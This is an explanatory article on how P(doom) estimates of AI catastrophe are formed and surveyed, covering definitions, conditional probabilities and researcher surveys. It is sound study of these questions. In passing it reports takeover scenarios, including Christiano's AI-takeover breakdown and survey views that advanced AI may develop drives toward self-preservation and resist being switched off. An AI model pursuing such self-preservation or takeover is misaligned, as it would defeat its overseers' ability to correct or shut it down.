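# P(doom): how estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are made, and how they entered public debate

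## What the number measures

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(rain) would mean the chance of rain. Researchers, company heads and journalists mostly use the term for a person's own estimate, and these estimates vary widely. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has given less than 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more than 95%. People also disagree about what counts as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers, lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization as the usual definitions, and finds no standard method for estimating the probability.

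One such estimate made general news in September 2026, after a researcher resigned in protest from the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that the risk from present models was low, Fox LA reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arising from AI systems that build their own more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

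Hubinger's estimate is unusually specific for a statement of this kind, since it includes an event (everyone dies) and a deadline (about September 2036). But it is compatible with very different opinions about how dangerous superintelligence is. If Hubinger thinks superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving by then, an overall risk just above 10% means that it kills everyone in roughly one case out of nine. If the chance of arrival is only 20%, the same overall risk means that it kills everyone more often than not. Interpreting the figure would also require knowing what Hubinger expects companies and governments to do in the meantime, and whether the figure has already been adjusted to account for colleagues who disagree.

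### Degrees of belief

An insurer might calculate a house's chance of burning down this year as 1 in 400 by counting houses and fires in past records. That probability is a frequency, and anyone with the same records will get the same answer. P(doom) can't be calculated this way because there are no records of civilizations that built superintelligence and whether they survived.

P(doom) is a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance is about as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The number depends on what the speaker knows and finds convincing, so two careful people can give different numbers without either making a calculation error. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate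 of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He also said in the interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Some rules apply even so. Extinction within a decade is one way for extinction to happen within a century, so Hubinger's figure implies more than 10% for the century too. And the chance that two things both happen follows from a simple product:

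p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

A conditional estimate is the probability of an event assuming that something else happens first. In this field, the condition is usually that somebody builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at almost all intellectual work). A person whose estimates break the rules of probability has made a mistake, whatever happens later.

Estimates can obey the rules of probability and still be inaccurate. The usual test of accuracy is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. This test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, so it can't be applied to a single forecast of extinction.

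Reports usually summarize many people's answers to a question with a single figure. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% but the mean is 20%, because the one very high answer raises the mean without changing the median. Real answers show a similar pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, gives a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10% for the 661 people who answered one of its questions about catastrophe, and a headline could accurately use either figure.

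### Which event, and by when

That survey's questions about catastrophe concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which combines two different outcomes. Extinction means that every living human dies. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, which could happen with billions of people alive and even comfortable. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both, along with any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts the irreversible collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe, but not disasters from which humanity could recover, and it points out that humanity is not extinct if a small population survives.

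An estimate can change a lot depending on whether doom allows for survivors. If doom means extinction, someone who expects AI to kill almost everybody but keep a few thousand people alive could truthfully report a p(doom) near zero. Some studies avoid this problem by counting any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, told Scripps News that the claim is about "literally everyone on the planet dying" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

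Other studies estimate the probability of much smaller events. Forecasting researchers often use "global catastrophe" to mean the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, or about 830 million people today. A report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative covers a still smaller event. More than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that AI would cause over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* set that figure beside Hinton's 10% for extinction, a very different event. A single bad cyberattack might cause the financial loss without killing anyone.

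News reports often put such figures side by side. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) placed Hubinger's estimate next to one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as evidence that others had held the same position for years. But Amodei's estimate covers a broader range of outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes Amodei as giving a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That includes extinction, but also many disasters that people could survive.

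Deadlines vary just as much. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements by well-known researchers. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gave about 20% when an interviewer asked about the chance of dying from AI before 2100. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period". Small changes in wording also matter. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the article gives Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade", but the summary above it has "this decade", which is about six years earlier.

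There is no general way to convert an estimate for one deadline into an estimate for another, because the Conversion depends on how the risk is spread over time. A constant 10% risk per decade would mean a 52% risk over seven decades (1 − 0.9⁷), but most people who worry about AI expect the danger to peak when very capable systems first appear. Someone who expects those systems within a few years might therefore give nearly the same probability for 2036 as for 2100, while someone who expects them in 2060 would give a probability near zero for 2036 and perhaps a high one for 2100.

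### What the estimate takes for granted

Many published figures are conditional, and people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat them. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He was describing what would happen "within a year of something like human level AI", so his figure is conditional on such AI arriving. In a widely quoted result of the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. That result is also conditional, in this case on AI that can outperform humans at every task. A respondent who doubts that such AI will ever exist could give a high answer and still think the overall risk is low.

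Estimates also depend on a second condition, which speakers rarely state, about what people do in response to the danger. An estimate might assume that AI companies carry on unimpeded, or it might average over everything that governments, companies and the public could do. Two people could therefore both say 80% but disagree about whether the danger can be reduced. One might think the chance is 80% whatever anyone tries. The other might think it is 88% if the companies carry on and 5% under an international halt, and give a halt a 10% chance of happening, which averages to about 80% (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.05). Only the second person would expect a treaty that halted development to lower the risk, from 88% to 5%.

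*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to p(doom) in a footnote because a single probability does not distinguish people who think the world cannot prevent catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. If most speakers mean the second but listeners assume the first, high estimates could discourage efforts that would have worked. The paper suggests giving several probabilities instead, each assuming a different response by society.

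### Whose opinion it is

A stated P(doom) may be the speaker's own estimate or one adjusted for other people's opinions, and the number alone doesn't show which. In a 2024 question-and-answer session, Hinton put the existential threat at more than 50%. He explained that his public figure was lower, at about 10 to 20%, because it took account of the opinions of everyone he knew, and other people thought the risk was smaller.

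Forecasters and philosophers distinguish independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. *Independent impression*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's guide to such terms, defines the first as a belief a person forms without deferring to what others believe. An all-things-considered belief allows for that deference. The entry traces the idea to a comment on the blog *Overcoming Bias* by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for people's opinions before they factored in everyone else's.

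Hinton's figure of over 50% is his independent impression, and his 10 to 20% is his all-things-considered estimate, adjusted for his colleagues' views. He can consistently hold both, just as a doctor can suspect a rare disease but consider it less likely after hearing that four good colleagues disagree. The adjusted figure is usually the better guide for deciding what to do, but it is worse for finding out what a group of experts thinks, because averaging Hinton's 10 to 20% with his colleagues' own estimates counts the colleagues' views twice. Most people who state a p(doom) do not say which kind they mean. Hubinger's "I personally think" may indicate an independent impression, but people also say "personally" to make clear that they are not speaking for their employer.

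Sources have applied the 10 to 20% estimate to different events. In 2025 TechSpot quoted Hinton as giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", and warning that this was "just a wild guess". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports the same range for human extinction within three decades.

### One set of beliefs, several answers

A made-up example shows how much these choices can change the number even when a person's beliefs stay the same. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and a 30% chance of arriving by some early deadline. They also give a 25% chance that humanity permanently loses control if AGI arrives, and a 40% chance of extinction if control is lost. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives a different p(doom) for each version of the question.

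| What "doom" means | Calculation | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment, given AGI | 0.25 | 25% |
| Disempowerment this century | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |
| Extinction this century | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.40 | 8% |
| Extinction by the early deadline | 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 | 3% |

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that AGI is the only route to disaster, that disaster follows it quickly, and that early AGI is no more dangerous than late AGI. Many would dispute the last assumption, because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Other people's views could also change the answers. If this person respects a colleague who puts the probability of disempowerment this century at 4%, and averages the two estimates, the 20% becomes 12%.

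Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, published a breakdown of this kind in 2023, though lists of p(doom) figures tend to give him a single entry of 50%. He gave a 46% chance that humanity will have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for systems that those systems build later. He put the chance that most humans die within the same ten years at 20%.

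Christiano's estimates of 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for mass death overlap, because a takeover may or may not be lethal. He thought most humans would die in about half of the takeovers (11 of the 22 points) and gave another 9% to mass death by other routes, such as more destructive wars. A further 15% for ruin with neither a takeover nor mass death, such as a permanent dystopia, brings the total to 46% (22 + 9 + 15). "Extinction" is a loose label for the 20%, since Christiano meant the death of more than half of humanity.

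Christiano said the estimates were imprecise. They could be 33% one day and 66% another, and should be read with "0.5 significant figures". They also changed with the conditions assumed. Asked about a world that made no effort to avoid a takeover, Christiano raised the 15% estimate for human-built systems to about 50%, but then doubted whether "no effort" described a coherent situation.

### Whether a vague number is worth having

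Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) argues that people worried about AI should drop the term because of ambiguities like these. King lists several things it can mean, including death from AI within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after AGI or superintelligence, assuming it arrives. These estimates depend on different questions. For a near deadline, whether language models can become AGI at all may matter most. An estimate that already assumes superintelligence depends instead on how difficult alignment is. People who don't say which meaning they intend can end up arguing about different things.

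A commenter under King's essay gave an example of how this happens. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, by which she means the probability of human disempowerment. Bob thinks disempowerment is even more likely than Alice does, but he takes "doom" to mean that AI kills everyone, so he answers 5%. Alice concludes that Bob is an optimist. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is about whether the technology is worth losing control for.

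King also thinks the term is a poor way to persuade people, because most find explicit probabilities odd, opponents dismiss them as made up, and a high figure has come to signal membership in a subculture. King recommends naming the exact event when talking to people who are comfortable with probability, and otherwise just saying that AI is risky.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* responds that most people have never heard the arguments about AI risk and don't know how worried the field is. An honest answer to "how likely do you think AI is to kill everyone?" tells them and invites them to ask why. "I am worried about AI" is less informative, because the speaker could mean 1% or 90%. The obvious objection is that 40%, unlike "I am worried", looks like a measurement.

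The vagueness matters more when the numbers are close together. In the made-up example, one person's beliefs produced answers from 3% to 25%, a spread of about eight times. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball debated AI, Tegmark gave more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Different definitions are unlikely to explain that gap of at least nine hundred times. Hubinger's "more than 10%", Hinton's 10 to 20% and Amodei's 25% are much closer, and they rest on different events, deadlines and conditions, so they cannot be used to tell which of the three is the most worried.

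## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Everyone who takes a survey answers the same question, so the answers are easier to compare than separate public statements. But the organizers must decide whom to ask, and most of the people they ask will not reply.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran one of the earliest surveys to ask AI researchers about catastrophe, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016). They sent a short questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of meetings about AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. Respondents had to assume that machines able to do most human jobs would someday exist, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects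 on humanity. On average, they gave 18% to the worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

That average depends heavily on the mix of groups. Respondents from the AGI meetings put the probability of existential catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8% for the most-cited authors. The response rate was also higher in the AGI group, at 65% compared with 29%. The AGI meetings supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so the average gives a lot of weight to people who had already chosen to spend several days discussing AGI.

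The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) draws on a more uniform group, researchers who have published papers at the field's main conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace kept Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run effects almost unchanged.

### How the survey works

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Any listed author qualified, regardless of seniority. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked.

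They then tested whether payment would raise the response rate. In a pilot, they offered 5% of the addresses $50 or an equal donation to charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everybody. Within three weeks, the team sent an announcement, an invitation and at least four reminders. The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's opinions about extinction would not affect whether they took part. By October 24, 2023, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median completion time of 16 minutes.

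The full questionnaire takes longer than sixteen minutes, so each person received a random selection of the questions. The few hundred people who see a particular question still represent all the respondents, though with a larger sampling error. The organizers can also test the effect of wording by asking two random groups about the same thing in different words. If the answers differ by more than chance would allow, the wording must be responsible.

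### The 2023 answers

Everyone in the 2023 round was asked about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to assume that such machines will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2,704 people who answered gave that outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 58% of them gave it at least 5%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

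Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Each person also received one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One covered any advance in AI, another covered only a failure to control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years.

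| What the 2023 question covered | People answering | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 37.8% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41.2% |

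Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* sometimes gives the threshold as "greater than" 10% instead of "at least", but that can't be right for the question about control, because if more than half of the group had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%, which it was not. The distinction matters because many people probably answered exactly 10%, a natural number to choose.

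Respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers (25th to 75th percentile) spans 29 percentage points for the question about control, 19 for the question about AI advances in general, and 19.9 for the question about the next 100 years.

The questions also count disempowerment, so the figures don't show how many respondents expect people to die. Grace acknowledges this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. Some people wrote comments about disasters other than extinction. Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the total, in which case "risk of extinction" is a misleading summary of the 5%.

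The team asked 671 people how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Yet 70% of the people asked about safety research wanted society to give it a higher priority. Someone can hold both opinions and also give a 5% chance of extreme disaster, since a probability that is small for most purposes is large when the outcome is the end of humanity.

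### Three rounds compared

For the much smaller 2016 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 (about 21%) replied. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 20% to an extremely good one. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, because another survey was using the other half, and 738 (17%) replied. The median for an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the median for an extremely good one had fallen to 10%.

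Because of the random assignment, only 162 people answered the 2022 question about failing to control AI, and only 149 answered the one about AI advances in general. Groups that small can give odd results by chance, but the much larger groups in 2023 produced the same medians, and means within about one percentage point of those from 2022.

The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome has been 5% in all three published rounds, which makes opinion look more stable than it was. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. When many people choose the same round number, the median can stay there even if many others change their answers. The four venues added to the survey in 2023 don't explain the fall, since authors from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else.

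Expectations about timing changed more. In 2016 the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. A little over a year later it was 2047, although the researchers did not consider such machines more dangerous than before.

Other surveys of similar researchers have produced somewhat different results. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, between the first two ESPAI rounds, and 524 of 2,652 took part. Their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Julian Michael and colleagues, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That survey included 327 people from a target population of 6,323. Agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible is compatible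 with assigning it almost any probability.

### The people who did not reply

Criticism of the 2023 round soon reached the general press, including Scientific American, which published *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A common complaint is that only about 15% of the people invited answered. Grace replies that this rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but lower rates for larger mailings, with about 10% expected for a list of more than 20,000 people. A survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025 had 53% more respondents than ESPAI but a response rate of only 4%.

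A normal response rate can still give a biased result if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and the difference would not have to be large. Among the 2023 respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. Respondents made up 15% of the people contacted. For the median of the whole group to be 5% or more, about 49% of the non-respondents would also have to give at least 5%:

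0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × 0.49 ≈ 0.50

If non-respondents were just ten percentage points less likely than respondents to put the risk at 5% or more, the true median would be below 5%. It might then be 3% or 4%, which would hardly change anyone's view of the subject. A median below 1% would require more than half of the non-respondents to put the risk below 1%.

To check for such differences, the team compared public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. People in Asia were slightly underrepresented, and those who had studied there tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for this would raise the overall figure. Grace also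 reports a median of at least 5% among people in industry and in academia, and among those who had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia.

These comparisons can't detect a difference in opinion between two people with similar careers. A more direct check uses respondents' answers about how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer that a researcher working on AI risk would presumably give. Grace then looked only at people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", who are unlikely to have taken the survey because of the subject. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

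This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried researchers were especially likely to take the survey, but it does not rule out that people who find the subject silly stayed away. The evidence on that second possibility is weaker. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but most of them had probably not seen any mention of extinction, which first came up on the third page. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to say why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from research of this kind.

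### The organizers' interests

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing AI risk, paid for the survey. Critics suspect that the results suit the funders. Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the budget goes to the respondents. Grace argues that it would be strange to spend around $100,000 on reducing bias if doing so created an obligation to introduce it.

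That answers a charge of dishonesty, but organizers who sincerely worry about AI might still choose or order the questions in a way that encourages worry. The survey's design offers some protection against this. Half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymized data, so anyone can redo the calculations. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski did so for the forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones.

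Recipients could see who was running the survey, since the invitations gave some of the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos, including that of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and each got a response rate of 8 to 9% before reminders. Grace describes this as an attempt to get more replies, not a careful experiment. The similar rates make it unlikely that the logos had a large effect on the response rate, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

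### Researchers as forecasters

Even a perfectly representative sample would show only what AI researchers believe. They know how the systems work, but publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't require skill at predicting how a technology will affect society. Studies of expert prediction in other fields have often found that experts predicted poorly.

The survey contains evidence that the answers are unreliable. Half of the respondents estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both questions were about the same belief, but the first group's forecast reached an even chance after 34 years and the second group's after 17. The gap between answers about tasks and answers about jobs was larger. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every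 task by 2047, but that they could do every job only by 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge these inconsistencies but point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be accurate. This happens when people's mistakes are independent and cancel out. Researchers who have read the same papers and news may well make the same mistakes, which averaging won't remove.

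Grace's other, more modest defense is that the survey shows some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People used to claim that none were, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it had been true. For this purpose it hardly matters whether the median is 5% or 3%, or whether the respondents can forecast. Grace also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or speed it up depends on assumptions about its dangers. Grace would treat the numbers as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful study.

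Time is another limitation. A respondent who spent 16 minutes on the survey had to give three estimates of dates or probabilities for each of four AI tasks before answering much else. The question about extinction probably got a minute or so. Grace responds that people who had already thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. But people who find an argument convincing tend to spend more time on it, so the comparison doesn't show what the others would say after longer reflection.

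Hurried respondents might also write 5% when they mean a far smaller probability, such as one in a million. Grace finds this unlikely, since someone who wanted to give a very low whole number could have written 0 or 1.

### The 2024 round and newer surveys

Grace ran the fourth round of ESPAI in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the fourth-round results should be out soon, and the same statement appeared in the FAQ three months later. By late March 2026 the results had still not been published, and the creator of the Manifold prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) had decided to extend its deadline to wait for them.

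Richard Hanania, a political commentator, has reported figures from an unnamed survey dated December 2024. A quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it above 25%. The event resembles the one in ESPAI's questions, and the year fits the fourth round, but AI Impacts has published nothing that confirms the connection.

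In December 2024, AI Impacts released Adamczewski's reanalysis of data from earlier rounds. The date could also come from that reanalysis, but the numbers don't support this explanation, because Hanania's quartiles are 24 points apart, while the published spans for the three extinction questions in 2023 were 19, 29 and 19.9 points. Without knowing who answered and the exact question, nobody can use the 10% median as evidence that researchers became more worried after 2023.

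In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between October 1 and 9, 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results. Of these, 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity, while 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. Asked whether a self-improving system could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible.

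The 9.7% is the share of respondents who thought an extremely negative effect was the most likely result. ESPAI's 9% is the mean probability that all its respondents, including the optimists, gave to an extremely bad outcome, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The survey that produced the 9.7% also had only 103 respondents, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on a result near 50%.

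Almost four in ten of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, probably the same one, favored slowing or stopping development. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, but the survey did not offer stopping as an answer.

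## How the choice of respondents and the wording change the answer

In every published ESPAI round, researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences have given a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. People who work on AI risk for a living give answers several times higher to similar questions. Changing either the respondents or the form of the question can produce gaps like this, and the largest gap on record comes from changing the form of the question.

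### Surveys of AI risk specialists

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed people who studied long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, two university research centers and MIRI. Forty-four replied. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

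Those figures depend on which organizations took part. The median was 70% among respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those who named another employer.

Another team surveyed much the same field in 2020 and received 75 responses. Its question covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including one caused by deliberate misuse. This is broader than what Bensinger asked about, so the estimates should have been higher, but they were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The difference in MIRI staff can't be the whole explanation, because Bensinger's other respondents also gave estimates well above 10%.

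The answer formats differed too. Bensinger asked for a number, while the 2020 team offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger thought such a list makes low answers look normal. But his own respondents may have known that he expected a high number. The two surveys differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference affected the answers.

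A more recent figure comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who lead work on AI safety and other extreme risks. In February 2026 the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, so the figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics.

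| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 655 conference authors, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 75 AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| 44 researchers on long-term AI topics, 2021 | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI did not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
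| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, equal to the median among conference authors. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand is unlikely to build a career on it or be invited to the summit. One critic complained of an echo chamber, in which organizers invite people who broadly agree, give them memos by prominent members of the group, and then report the poll results as the views of the field's leaders. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos.

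Even within this group, people understood the question differently. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

### Knowledge and concern

Specialists may give higher numbers because they know arguments that other researchers have never heard, or because people who already find AI alarming are more likely to become specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field reached most of the safety researchers through a safety fellowship in Cambridge.

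Respondents first rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Of these respondents, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Only 23% knew scalable oversight that well, a term for ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. For instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, the share was 21%. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Machine-learning terms could be unfamiliar too, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model.

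Field then asked how far people agreed with nine statements, based on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always turn off a misbehaving system. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". People with the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to think that advanced systems would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The first group wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms.

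Many respondents did not clearly belong to either camp. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). About ten safety researchers in the sample could account for much of this correlation, because they know the vocabulary from their jobs and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated. A more striking difference is that 15% of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" thought humans could always turn off a misbehaving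 AI, compared with 41% of the others, but only about 25 people knew the term.

In a more direct test within the survey, Field randomly assigned each person a short passage to read and then repeated the nine statements. Three passages warned about advanced technology: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the software engineer Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner on the near future of AI. The fourth, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, served as a comparison. Concern rose slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

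In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. This could be because hearing the arguments raises people's estimates, or because people who already think the risk is high spend more time on the subject. To distinguish between these explanations, a study would have to measure people's estimates before and after they hear the arguments.

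### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a public book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case for expecting superintelligence to kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments and questions for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and the study matched the before and after responses of 89 of them.

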